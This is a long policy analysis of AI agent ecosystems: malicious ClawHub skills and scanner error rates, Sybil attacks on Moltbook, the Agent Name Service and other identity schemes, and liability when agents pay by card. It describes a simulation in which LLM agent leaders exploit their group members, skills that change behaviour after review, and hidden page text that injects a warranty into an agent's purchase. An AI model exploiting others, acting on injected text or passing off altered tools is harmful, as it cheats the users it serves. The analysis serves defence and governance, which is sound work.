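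Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five bad skills between February and May that ClawHub had not blocked. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts behind them. One skill presented itself as a financial adviser but steered users to products through links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations after installation, and a scan of the uploaded folder could not reveal those later recommendations. Unit 42's findings prove that the screening missed some bad skills, but not how many. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills, including a Koi product.

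The best evidence on error rates comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested six detectors on skills already labelled malicious or harmless. The most accurate overall, skill-vetter, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones, but no marketplace uses it. The best one in use, Cisco's skill-scanner on the rival marketplace SkillMD, missed 4.9% and wrongly flagged 17.8%. Performance also depended heavily on the language model inside the detector. On one set of real-world skills, a Tencent detector that ClawHub uses scored 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

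Detectors often raised false alarms because they flagged something sensitive, such as access to a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. This may help explain why SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills in the same study. Users who see that advice on nearly half the skills will probably learn to ignore it.

### How much people can review

Even a good detector leaves people a lot of work, as a rough calculation shows. If 0.3% of the skills in a marketplace of 85,000 were malicious, there would be 255 malicious skills. A detector with skill-vetter's error rates would catch about 237 of them and miss 18. It would also flag about 5,340 harmless skills, or roughly 23 for every malicious one it caught.

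If a reviewer spent fifteen minutes on each flagged skill, clearing the backlog would take one person about 1,400 hours, or nine months. Checking all 25,504 skills that ClawScan rated suspicious in May would take three and a half years, and checking the whole marketplace would take about twelve. A large company could hire a team for this, but a free open-source project would struggle, especially since every update could need another review.

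Fifteen minutes is also optimistic for the hard cases. Yang and colleagues re-examined 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and agreed that only 95 were. They judged the rest harmless, risky without bad intent, or impossible to classify with confidence. More reviewers would not remove such disagreement, so a marketplace also needs a written standard for what it will refuse.

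AI has widened the gap between how fast skills can be written and how fast they can be reviewed. In work for the UK AI Security Institute, Stein found that the share of new MCP servers written with AI rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. That figure does not cover ClawHub skills, but the share is probably high there too, because skills are mostly text, which language models produce easily. Writing a tool with AI does not make it malicious, but if a publisher can generate a skill in a minute and a reviewer needs fifteen to check it, the reviewer falls further behind with every upload.

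AI authorship also removes some of the clues that reviewers use. Antiy found malicious skills with 500 to 700 lines of documentation, which it suspected AI had written. A long, careful manual used to be weak evidence that a publisher had put real work into a tool, but producing one now takes almost no effort.

Koi concluded that manual review cannot keep up once a marketplace passes 2,000 skills. That seems right for a small team that reads everything, and ClawHub has responded by having a language model do most of the reading. This solves the problem of volume, but one model may help write a skill, another approve it and a third carry it out, possibly with the same blind spots. Reviewers could therefore spend some of their time checking a random sample of approved skills. If they looked only at flagged skills, they would not learn how many bad ones the model approves.

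### Four ways to run a marketplace

ClawHub began with open publication, where anyone can upload a skill and problems are discovered later. The opposite extreme is central review, where the marketplace must approve each skill before it appears. Between the two, a marketplace can verify who its publishers are, or use staged trust, which gives publishers more freedom as they build up a record.

App stores and open-source package registries have tried versions of these for years. Apple reviews apps before they appear in its store. The npm and PyPI registries, which distribute JavaScript and Python code, let developers publish almost immediately.

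| | App stores | Package registries | ClawHub after ClawHavoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Must get past a review, and some does | Can go online at once and stay until someone finds it | Must get past automated scans, and some does |
| Delay for publishers | Hours or days | Almost none | Mostly the time a scan takes |
| Cost of review | High; developers' fees and commissions help cover it | Low per package; owners, donors and volunteers carry it | Low per skill; outside companies supply much of the scanning |
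| Power of the reviewer | Great, especially where users have no other store | Limited, and mostly used after publication | Moderate, since users can get skills elsewhere |

The table does not rank the three by how much malware they carry, because studies of each use different definitions, but none has solved the problem. Antiy, which has helped Chinese phone makers design their app-store checks, describes a long contest in which stores combine review before listing with automated analysis, spot checks and user reports. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that vetting was weak and that developers could change what a skill did after it was approved. The financial adviser on ClawHub exploited the same gap. Koc and colleagues also cite research showing that many rule-breaking browser extensions resembled ones that reviewers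 had already examined.

Central review would probably have stopped most of ClawHavoc, which relied on hundreds of near-identical uploads. It would also have delayed every honest publisher and given one organisation the power to decide what three million people's agents could easily learn to do. That power can create conflicts of interest. Apple reviews apps that compete with its own, and a ClawHub reviewer could face a similar conflict if a skill competed with a product from a company that supplies ClawHub's scanners.

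Verifying publishers makes it easier to find the person behind a bad skill, but it may save less work than expected. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), one of the few studies to count publishers, found an average of 1.7 listings per publisher in a sample of 2,362 ClawHub listings. At that rate, 85,000 skills would have about 50,000 publishers. The true number is probably lower, because a sample misses some of each publisher's other listings, but there would still be many identities to check. A trusted author can also publish a skill that needs further review, as the Roku skill shows.

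Staged trust fits the evidence from ClawHavoc best. If ClawHub had limited each new account to five skills, the twelve accounts that Antiy identified could have published 44 packages between them instead of 1,184. The attackers would have needed at least 237 accounts to reach the same total. They might have created them, since a week-old GitHub account is easy to get, but doing so would have taken more planning and given ClawHub more chances to notice a pattern. Few honest newcomers need to publish more than five skills in their first month.

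ClawHub could also vary the review by what a skill can do. A skill that formats text could go online after a scan, while one that handles passwords or money could require review by a person first. Any staged system gives people a reason to steal or buy accounts with good records, so established publishers would still need occasional checks.

Stricter rules at ClawHub would also achieve less if publishers can go elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, or on a smaller site called skills.rest. Skills follow an open standard, so a publisher whom ClawHub rejects can offer the same folder on those sites. Stricter rules would still protect the many users who never look beyond OpenClaw's own marketplace.

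### Who pays, who hears appeals and who warns users

ClawHub relies on VirusTotal, NVIDIA and Tencent for much of its scanning. These companies get data and publicity from the work, but if one lost interest, the foundation would have to replace its scanner. None of them has taken on the human review that their scanners make necessary.

A publishing fee is one way to fund the review of skills. If 50,000 publishers each paid $25 a year, they would raise $1.25 million. That would cover a fifteen-minute review of every skill, which would cost about $1.06 million at $50 an hour. But many hobbyists would leave rather than pay, and some would move to marketplaces that neither charge nor scan. Charging only those who want to publish many skills, or skills that handle money, would drive away fewer hobbyists and still make mass uploads more expensive.

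Publishers need a way to appeal when the screening wrongly flags a skill. Under the February procedure, a publisher who disputes a flag emails OpenClaw, which reviews its own decision. That may work for a few dozen complaints, but in the calculation above, a good detector would wrongly flag more than 5,000 skills, and a skill can lose most of its users even if a warning leaves it online. A fairer process would give the publisher a reason and a deadline, and send the appeal to someone who had no part in the original decision. The foundation could appoint that reviewer without giving up control of the marketplace. Skills that ClawHub hides after three user reports need the fastest review, because they disappear before anyone has checked whether the reports are true.

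Users of a withdrawn skill are in a worse position than its publisher. The February procedure blocks new downloads but includes no step for telling people who already have the skill, so their agents can go on using the copies on their computers. Koc and colleagues cite a study of a similar problem in package registries, where malicious Python packages remained available from mirror sites after their discovery. Removing the skill may not be enough, since Unit 42 reports that some early ClawHub malware kept running afterwards. Users need to be told what to clean up and which passwords to change.

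Clawdex can warn people who have installed it, but the users most at risk have probably never heard of it. A malicious publisher will not warn anyone. The duty to warn fits best with the foundation behind both ClawHub, which has a record of the skills it has withdrawn, and the OpenClaw software, which can identify the skills installed on each computer. OpenClaw could check a public list of withdrawn skills every day and alert the user to any match, so ClawHub would not need to record who installed what.

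The software could go further and disable the skill automatically, as Android can with harmful apps. That would protect users who ignore warnings, but it would also let the foundation switch off software on millions of personal computers, sometimes by mistake and perhaps in the middle of a task. The benefit is probably worth that risk for confirmed malware, while a warning leaves the decision with the user when ClawHub has only labelled a skill suspicious.

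## Moltbook and the Agent Name Service: who stands behind an agent

ClawHub's operators could at least tell which account had uploaded a skill, but even that was uncertain on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents there post, comment and vote on one another's posts, and the votes add up to a reputation score called karma. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy marvelled that they were "self-organizing". Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and alter the site's database.

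Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook did not limit how many agents a person could register and had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Fortune (2026) reported that the site's own count of agents had passed 1.6 million by February 5.

Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio of agents to owners supports the claim about fleets, but it doesn't show how many posts people wrote themselves. It is also an average, so a few owners could have had enormous numbers of agents while thousands had one each. Running several agents is not dishonest in itself. The open database let anyone take over any account, so the name on a post didn't prove who had written it. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of Wiz's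 report, but it still could not tell agents from people.

### How one owner manufactures a reputation

In 2002, the computer scientist John Douceur introduced the term "Sybil attack" for one party posing as many. He showed that, except under unrealistic assumptions, a network cannot rule out such attacks unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

Suppose a marketplace ranks sellers' agents by their share of positive ratings. An honest agent selling monitors has 36 positive ratings out of 40, a score of 90%. A dishonest competitor has 2 out of 10, a score of 20%. The competitor's owner then registers 88 more agents, the average number per owner on Moltbook, and has each leave a positive rating. This raises the competitor's score to (2 + 88) / (10 + 88), or 91.8%. It now ranks above the honest seller and appears to have more than twice as many customers.

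Fewer agents would have been enough. If a seller has g positive ratings out of n, it needs (tn − g) / (1 − t) fake positive ratings to reach a target score t. Here the seller needs (0.9 × 10 − 2) / 0.1, or 70.

The marketplace could give more weight to raters with good reputations, but one person's 88 agents can rate one another, producing 88 × 87 = 7,656 favourable ratings. Charging for ratings works better, though perhaps not well enough. If the marketplace accepted ratings only after a purchase and took a $5 commission each time, 70 fake ratings would cost $350. The seller could recover that from one order for twenty monitors overpriced by $50 each.

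Moltbook's exposed records included an account with 502,223 karma and only 18 followers. The karma might have been manufactured, but it might also have come from a few popular posts or from tampering with the database.

The most effective remedy is to count principals instead of agents. The 88 fake ratings then count as one, and the dishonest seller's score is 3 / 11, or 27%. To do this, somebody has to establish which agents share a principal.

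### Whether agents can police one another

Agents might manage without such an authority if they criticised bad behaviour themselves and refused to deal with offenders. Moltbook is poor evidence for norms of this kind, because a person may have written what looks like one agent's rebuke of another, and a hundred agents that agree may share an owner.

Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers control every participant. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) tested whether agents would form groups and restrain their leaders by leaving when mistreated. In its game, an agent on its own loses 1 per round. Members of a group split that loss equally, but each member except the leader also loses 0.6 per round by giving up control. Joining is therefore worthwhile only in groups of three or more. The leader can also take 0.4 per round from each member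 it chooses to exploit, and members can leave only every five rounds.

The threat of leaving weakens as a group grows. When a member leaves a group of seven, the leader's share of the cost rises from 1/7 to 1/6, or by about 0.024 per round. Over the roughly 95 further rounds that the leader can expect to play, this adds up to about 2.3. Exploiting the member for five rounds brings in slightly less than 2, so the leader does better by behaving. In a group of eight, the loss falls to about 1.7 and exploitation pays. The general condition for good behaviour is

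m(m − 1) ≤ κδᴸ / (d(1 − δᴸ)),

where m is the size of the group, κ the shared cost (1), d the amount taken (0.4), δ the chance that play continues after each round (0.99) and L the number of rounds between chances to leave (5). This assumes that every exploited member leaves and that the leader never replaces it. Under those assumptions, thirty agents would need at least five groups if all of them were to have leaders with no reason to exploit them.

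Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran ten simulations, each with 30 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 20 periods of five rounds. All the agents began under one leader in five simulations and independently in the other five. Several groups formed in every simulation. At least two groups of three to seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but groups kept growing, exploiting their members and breaking up. After the first period, members were exploited 53% of the time in the simulations that began with one leader and 42% of the time in the others. Leaders took 92% of the gains from cooperation when agents began independently and 104% when agents began under one leader, which means that members as a whole would have done better alone in the simulations that began with one leader.

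Exploited members always found out and left, but the threat of leaving failed, largely because leaders could attract replacements and members who had left could later return. The researchers also presented the same decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, which chose to exploit additional members in 42% of cases, compared with 32% for Luna. The expectation that replacements would come also appeared more often in its explanations.

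The simulations tested the effect of letting agents leave a leader, but they did not test reputation. Agents could not see how a leader had treated others, so nobody could warn newcomers. A shared record of past conduct might have kept new agents from replacing those who left. On the open internet, such a record would be vulnerable to Sybil attacks, and a disgraced leader could start again under a new name. The game was also designed to make exploitation profitable, so its exploitation rates are not a forecast for real deployments.

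Agents' own norms and reputations can probably help where the same identifiable parties deal with one another repeatedly. They cannot replace outside rules in an open environment, because they depend on someone establishing who the parties are, and because a deployer can rewrite its agent's instructions overnight, whatever norms the agent has followed.

### What five identity schemes prove

Several schemes offer to link an agent to somebody. They prove different things, and none of them proves that the software is an AI.

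| Scheme | What it proves | Who issues it | Who checks it | How it is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Name Service | The agent's operator controls a domain name and registered this version of the agent | A registration authority, working with certificate authorities | Any service or agent that adds the check | The authority revokes the registration and records this in a public log |
| Web Bot Auth | A web request came from the operator of a particular domain | Nobody; the operator publishes its own key | The website, or a company that filters its traffic | The operator removes the key, or the filtering company stops accepting it |
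| Decentralised identifier | The sender holds the key linked to an identifier | Nobody; the holder creates it | Anyone who can look up the identifier | The holder replaces or deactivates the key, if the type of identifier allows it |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer vouches for a claim, such as whom the agent acts for | Any organisation that the checker trusts | Whoever receives the credential | The issuer marks it as revoked on a status list |
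| Delegation token | A user or company allowed the agent to do certain things | The server where the user signs in and gives permission | The service that the agent wants to use | The server revokes the token or declines to renew it |

### How the Agent Name Service works

The Agent Name Service (ANS) links each agent to a domain name that its operator controls. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, took on the service on November 10, 2026. Eleven organisations support it, including GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Salesforce. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an April draft, describes how the linking works. The current specification, which has seven documents, may differ in some details.

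Under the April draft, a monitor supplier would register its sales agent as follows:

1. The supplier sends a registration authority its domain name, the agent's version number, the address where the agent takes requests, and a request for a certificate.
2. The authority asks the supplier to prove control of the domain, for example by placing a particular value in the domain's records.
3. The supplier obtains two certificates. A public certificate authority issues an ordinary one for the domain, and a private authority issues one that names this version of the agent.
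4. The registration authority enters the registration in a public log, which anyone can check for later tampering.
5. The supplier adds records to the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that others can find the log entry.

A buyer's agent then chooses how much to check. At the "bronze" level, it verifies the ordinary certificate, as a browser would. At "silver", it also compares that certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's records, and at "gold", it checks the log as well. These levels describe what the buyer has checked, so a supplier cannot assign itself the gold level.

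Courtney and colleagues illustrate the need for ANS with a payment agent that is told to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An impostor has set up a look-alike domain with a valid ordinary certificate, which proves only that the certificate's holder controls that domain. But the minimum ANS registration proves little more about the holder's identity, so the impostor could register the look-alike domain with ANS too. The payment agent would be safe if it already knew the supplier's real domain, or if it insisted on proof of the supplier's legal identity, which ANS supports but does not require.

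In the first version of the proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the registration authority also validated the legal entity behind each agent. The second version keeps the minimum for registration "intentionally low", which should bring in more agents but makes registration weaker evidence of who is responsible for them.

ANS also makes Sybil attacks more expensive but doesn't prevent them. A domain owner can create any number of subdomains for free and register an agent at each. A marketplace could count all agents on one domain as a single voter. The attacker would then need a separate domain for each agent. At about $10 a year per domain, the 70 agents in the ratings example would cost about $700 a year.

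Every change to an agent's software requires a new version number and a new registration. This rule is aimed at suppliers that pass a security audit and then quietly change their model. But the registration authority cannot see what is actually running, so the log records only the version the supplier declared. Courtney and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

GoDaddy employees hold three of the five seats on the ANS steering committee, according to Rudra (2026) in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*. GoDaddy sells domain names, so it benefits from a scheme that requires every agent to have one. The committee must hold an election within twelve months, after which no company may have half or more of the seats. The April draft left the fees and the process for settling disputes over names to a later document.

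### Signed requests and portable credentials

ANS mainly suits agents that other software needs to find, while Web Bot Auth suits agents that visit websites. The operator publishes a public key at its own domain and signs each request with the matching secret key. The signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time, so someone who copies it cannot use it on another site or after it expires. The website, or a company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

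The site learns which company operates the agent, but not which of that company's customers sent it. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means the site cannot ban one abusive customer without the operator's help. If the operator does nothing, the site has to tolerate the abuse or refuse all of the operator's customers.

A decentralised identifier is a string of characters that leads to a document containing the holder's public keys, and it does not depend on any operator. Some types keep the document on a website, others use a blockchain, and the simplest derive it from the identifier itself. Many of these identifiers can stay with an agent when it moves to another platform, whereas an ANS identity is tied to a domain. But anyone can create thousands of decentralised identifiers at little or no cost, so on their own they are no defence against a Sybil attack.

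Their main use is to give an issuer something to attach a verifiable credential to. A bank, for instance, could sign a statement that the agent with a given identifier acts for one of its business customers. The agent presents the statement and proves that it holds the matching key. The counterparty checks the bank's signature, the expiry date and whether the bank has revoked the statement. These checks would work the same way if the issuer were a company that the agent's owner set up the day before, so the counterparty still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer to vouch for the agent.

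### Who gave the agent permission

An agent's identity does not show what its principal has allowed it to do. OAuth, the standard that lets people give an app access to their calendar without sharing a password, handles permissions. The user signs in to a server and approves the agent's request, and the server gives the agent a token that grants limited, temporary access. An agent can exchange its token for a narrower one before handing part of the task to a second agent.

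Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, describes meetings that began in September, at which OAuth's maintainers re-examined old assumptions as software acts with less human involvement. The maintainers work within the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, they discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. A million people may run the same agent software, so an identifier for the software does not show which copy made a purchase or who sent that copy.

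Another session in November concerned records. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a proposal rather than an adopted standard, is meant to let an investigator reconstruct the chain from a user's intention to an agent's action, including every handover. Each participant would keep its own records and pass along enough context to connect them to the others'. According to a later IETF draft, independent logs and proof of a record's origin would be optional.

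In the monitor purchase, such records could show whether the company had approved the budget. The buyer would need them most when dealing with a dishonest tool operator, but they would be least reliable then, because the operator would have good reason to falsify them or keep none.

The proposal is at an early stage. The IETF declined a request for a session on it in July, according to the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The IETF agenda for November's 90-minute session set aside half an hour for open discussion of the work's scope and barred presentations of specific solutions.

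### Withdrawing an identity

Under the April ANS draft, an operator can revoke its own agent's registration, for instance when it retires the agent. The registration authority must revoke the registration if the domain changes hands. Independent monitors compare what an agent publishes with the log's records. If enough of them report the same mismatch and the authority confirms it, the authority suspends the agent, and directories that follow the log delist it. These rules cover changes of control and altered records, but a buyer cheated by an agent cannot use them to have it removed.

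People who rely on a registration also need to learn when it is revoked. The draft's target is for certificate status services to reflect a revocation within five minutes, but this helps only if the other party checks. If the log is unreachable, the draft allows callers to fall back on weaker checks and record that they did. Many web browsers had a similar weakness: they accepted a certificate when the service that reports revocations did not answer, so an attacker who could block the answer could keep using a revoked certificate. An ANS agent may also carry a stored receipt from the log, which lets others verify its registration without contacting the log. The receipt proves that the agent was registered, but not whether the authority has since revoked the registration.

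Partly for this reason, the web has moved towards certificates that expire quickly. Let's Encrypt, whose certificates have traditionally lasted 90 days, now also offers six-day ones. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody checks for revocation, the key stays useful for an average of 45 days with a 90-day certificate and three days with a six-day one. The example registration in the ANS draft lasts seven months, so a stolen key would stay useful for about three and a half months on average.

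A three-day certificate is short-lived for a website, but an impostor agent making 100 purchases an hour could make 7,200 before it expired. Delegation tokens that last minutes suit purchases better, though the agent must keep renewing them and stops working if the issuing server fails.

### Why web certificates became nearly universal

Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, certifies only that an applicant controls a domain. Software can check this in seconds at almost no cost. ANS uses the same protocol for this check, and its software kit combines the whole registration into one command. For a business that already has a website, registering an agent could become as easy as obtaining a certificate. But most people who run OpenClaw on a laptop have no domain. An automated domain check also cannot establish whom an agent acts for and with what authority, which is often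 what a counterparty most wants to know.

Let's Encrypt also had the advantage that browsers already checked certificates when it started, and an established authority vouched for its certificates so that browsers would accept them. With ANS, platforms have to add the check themselves, as Rudra points out, and they must install the private authority's root certificate before they can verify a versioned agent certificate. Operators gain little by registering until many platforms check, which is of little use to platforms until many operators register. Some adoption has begun, since AGNTCY, a directory of agents, can now verify ANS identities.

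Website owners also came under pressure in 2018, when Google's Chrome browser began labelling all unencrypted pages "not secure", which gave even small sites a reason to get a certificate. Agents face less consistent pressure, since only some sites refuse those that cannot prove who they are. If Meta, OpenAI and the main traffic-filtering companies agreed on one scheme, much of consumer agent traffic could become identifiable within months. This seems the most likely way for identification to spread, but people who run their own agents would then depend on the filtering companies to let those agents through.

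Finally, browser makers could punish bad issuers. In 2011, they stopped trusting the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar after intruders used its systems to issue false certificates. No one has comparable power over those who vouch for agents. Courtney and colleagues hope that a standards body will eventually oversee competing registration authorities. The Linux Foundation now hosts ANS, but it cannot make platforms reject a bad issuer's certificates.

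### Accountability without a name

The case against identifying agents is strongest for people who use them in private matters. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, fits a budget, and allows them to attend a job interview without their employer finding out. A browsing history would show only visits to airline websites, whereas the agent's instructions reveal the person's health, finances and plans. If every service saw the same identifier, they could combine their information about that person.

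ANS keeps a public log and never deletes entries, which helps buyers investigate suppliers. But a person who registered a home assistant under a family domain would leave a permanent public record of it. Compulsory identification could also exclude people who lack official documents or have good reason to fear their government.

One reply is that a service often doesn't need to know who the user is. Flanagan points out that an agent can prove it is authorised to do something without revealing who authorised it. A hotel, for example, needs to know that someone will pay and that the agent may make the booking. Payment credentials can meet part of that need without revealing anything else about the customer.

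Cryptography can also limit each person to one account without naming anyone. A trusted issuer checks a person's identity once and issues a credential that contains a secret number. When the person's agent joins a marketplace, it proves that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential, and combines the secret number with the marketplace's name to produce a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at that marketplace, so one person's 88 agents would share one pseudonym and one vote. The person would have a different pseudonym at another marketplace, so the two marketplaces could not use pseudonyms to match their records.

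To make the person accountable as well, the credential can include their encrypted name, with proof that it is the name the issuer checked. The marketplace cannot read the name, but a separate body that holds the decryption key can, for instance after a court order.

These designs make large-scale deception much harder, but they still require trust in whoever holds the decryption key, who may be careless or come under government pressure. Splitting the key between several organisations reduces that risk. People can also sell or lend their credentials. If enough people would sell theirs for $10, an attacker could buy the 70 identities in the ratings example for $700, the same price as 70 domains. Limiting each person to one credential would at least make a second batch harder to find, because sellers could not get replacements.

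How much identification an agent needs should depend on what it does. An agent that reads a public page needs none, and one that votes or leaves ratings needs only a pseudonym that its owner cannot duplicate. An agent that signs contracts or sells goods should be traceable to a legal person. None of these schemes can trace an agent whose deployer never joined one, and governments should decide whether to make registration compulsory.

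### A known operator can still cheat

In the monitor purchase, the malicious comparison tool could pass every check in the ANS draft and still return false ratings. Its operator would control its own domain, hold valid certificates and appear in the log. Web certificates have the same limitation, since fraudsters can get them for a fake bank site as easily as others can for an honest one.

Courtney and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the registration authority answers only one question, "Who are you?", and they leave conduct to others. Auditors could vouch for an operator's security practices, and scoring services could track completed transactions and disputes. But an audit covers only the period examined, and an operator can change its behaviour the next day. The scores bring back the Sybil problem, because two agents with the same owner can build up a flawless history by trading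 with each other. A scoring service could discount those trades if both agents had disclosed the same legal owner, but ANS makes that disclosure optional, and a cheat would leave it out.

An agent's good record can also pass to new owners. ANS ties an agent's history to its domain so that the history survives software updates. If someone buys the domain, the authority should notice the new owner and revoke the old registration. But if someone buys the company that owns the domain, the registered owner stays the same, and the new management inherits a reputation it did not earn.

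Knowing who is behind an agent gives a cheated buyer someone to pursue, but whether the buyer gets any money back depends on the contract, the payment method and the law.

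## Card payments by agents: who bears the loss from a bad purchase

When a card purchase goes wrong, the buyer can often recover the money without suing or even finding the seller. In a process called a chargeback, the bank that issued the card refunds the buyer and reclaims the sum from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. Visa, Mastercard and American Express are now opening their networks to AI agents, but they designed their dispute procedures for people who choose their own purchases.

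### How an agent pays by card

Visa illustrates its programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, with a cardholder called Julie who wants new shoes:

1. Julie registers her card with the agent. Her bank confirms her identity, and Visa issues a token, a substitute card number that only this agent can use.
2. She chooses a pair the agent has found and approves the purchase with a passkey, a login credential stored on her device.
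3. The agent requests payment details for that amount at that shop, and Visa checks the request against Julie's instruction.
4. The agent enters the details at the shop's checkout.
5. The shop's bank sends a payment request through Visa's network to Julie's bank. Visa checks that it matches the details it gave the agent, and Julie's bank approves or declines it.

Each party sees a different part of the purchase. The shop sees the order and can check that the agent is registered, but never receives the real card number. The shop's bank sees a payment request with the amount, the shop and a token. Julie's bank sees the same request with an identifier that marks the purchase as an agent's. Visa adds this identifier so that banks can apply different risk rules. Neither bank can see why the agent suggested those shoes.

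Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and gives them tokens. Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, explains that a shop can take part without new software. The company that filters the shop's web traffic recognises the agent by its signed requests, and the agent enters its token in the ordinary card fields. A shop that connects its systems more closely also receives "purchase intent data", such as the basket's contents, the spending limit and how long the instruction is valid. Fourez, Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents these data as an audit trail for disputes.

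OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on November 13, 2026 for some American subscribers, gives the agent less freedom. The user approves every purchase with a check such as Face ID, and must approve it again if the seller, items, amount or delivery details change.

### Proof of what the buyer approved

If the buyer is absent when the agent pays, the outcome of a later dispute depends on what the buyer had agreed to. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is developing a standard way to prove that agreement, based on designs that Google and Mastercard contributed. FIDO's technology chief, Nishant Kaushik, describes two signed records called mandates, one for what the user wants to buy and one for how the user wants to pay. Both start "open", with limits such as "a 27-inch monitor" and "up to $300", and become "closed" when the agent settles on a particular order at a particular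 price. Any later change to a mandate can be detected.

The shop and the bank can receive different extracts from these records, which protects the buyer's privacy. It could also save the buyer money if the shop's extract omits the spending limit, because a shop that knows the limit is $300 has little reason to charge $260.

A signature shows that the buyer approved an instruction, but the instruction may still be too vague to check a purchase against. A bank can compare "Buy this model from this shop for under $300" with the receipt, but it can't do that with "Find me a good monitor", however securely the buyer signed it. Participants at a June 2026 meeting, summarised in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026), worried that agents were moving towards open-ended conversation, which makes it harder to establish what the buyer consented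 to. They also thought that the obvious remedy, limiting agents to standard instructions, would make them less useful.

### One monitor, four bad purchases

Suppose a shopper in the United States asks an agent to buy a new 27-inch monitor for at most $300 and pays by credit card. The table shows who would most likely bear the loss in four versions of the purchase. American Express has announced the protection in the last column but has not yet launched it.

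| What goes wrong | Loss | Visa, registered agent | Card number given to an unregistered agent | American Express, planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a 24-inch monitor that the shop described correctly | $280, or $30 in return costs if the shop takes it back | Shopper | Shop if the bank accepts a fraud claim, otherwise shopper | American Express |
| The agent pays $330 for the right monitor | $30 above the limit | None if Visa blocks the payment; otherwise unclear | Shop if the bank accepts a fraud claim, otherwise shopper | American Express |
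| The shop sells a used monitor as new | $300 | Shop | Shop | Shop |
| A comparison tool steers the agent to a monitor that costs $250 elsewhere | $50 | Shopper | Shopper | Probably shopper |

Under Visa's rules, the shopper probably pays for the 24-inch monitor. According to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a provision in the edition of October 24, 2026 makes cardholders responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. The shop sent exactly what the agent ordered, so a complaint that the goods were "not as described" should fail. But Visa has no separate procedure for agent disputes and does not tell banks how much weight to give the provision. Chargeflow sells chargeback services to shops, so it has a reason to stress their risks, but here it is reporting a rule that favours them.

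American law would probably help the shopper only a little. It caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50. But use is unauthorised only if whoever used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority to do so, and a shopper who hands an agent a card has arguably given it that authority. Regulators have not yet applied this definition to agents.

Debit cards offer less protection than credit cards. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. Under the federal rule for electronic transfers, the payment probably counts as authorised because the consumer gave the agent access to the account. A credit card customer can at least dispute goods that were "not as agreed". TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* warns that people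 who dislike an agent's choice may use this category because it is the closest fit.

In the $330 version, Visa's checks should stop the payment because the amount exceeds the shopper's instruction. They are less likely to catch the 24-inch screen, since a payment request normally includes the price and the shop but not the screen size. If the agent is outside any programme and the payment goes through, nobody has settled whether the agent lacked authority for the whole $330 or only for the extra $30. Participants in Clifford Chance's roundtable discussed almost the same case, a £202 purchase under a £200 limit, and suggested that shops decide which agents to accept. Visa does require registered providers to stay within the cardholder's criteria and can disqualify those that don't, but disqualifying a provider does not refund the shopper.

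American Express plans to treat the 24-inch screen and the $330 price as agent errors. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, the company would cover the full charge and other reasonable costs once the shopper had tried to return the item. The agent must be registered and must have sent the company the shopper's authenticated instruction. American Express may reject claims based on subjective words such as "best", and it can change the terms at any time. It has not said publicly whether it would try to recover the money from the shop.

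The used monitor is the easiest case, because chargebacks already cover goods that don't match their description. If the shop has gone out of business, its bank bears the $300 loss. A seller could also deceive the agent without lying about the goods. For example, hidden text on the product page could make the agent add a $60 warranty to a $240 monitor. The total would be within the limit, and both items would match their descriptions. A signed mandate that lists only a monitor would be the shopper's best evidence, but neither Visa nor Mastercard has a dispute category for manipulating a buyer's software.

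When a comparison tool gives false ratings, the shop has not lied and the tool's operator is not a party to the payment. Buyers have never been able to charge back the amount they overpaid because of bad advice. The company that bought twenty monitors on false ratings would lose $1,000, having overpaid by $50 on each, and most of the consumer law described here would not apply to it.

### Who should pay for an agent's mistake

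None of the networks' rules makes the agent's provider pay. Under its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI neither decides nor funds refunds unless the law requires it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports a New York enforcement attorney's argument that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

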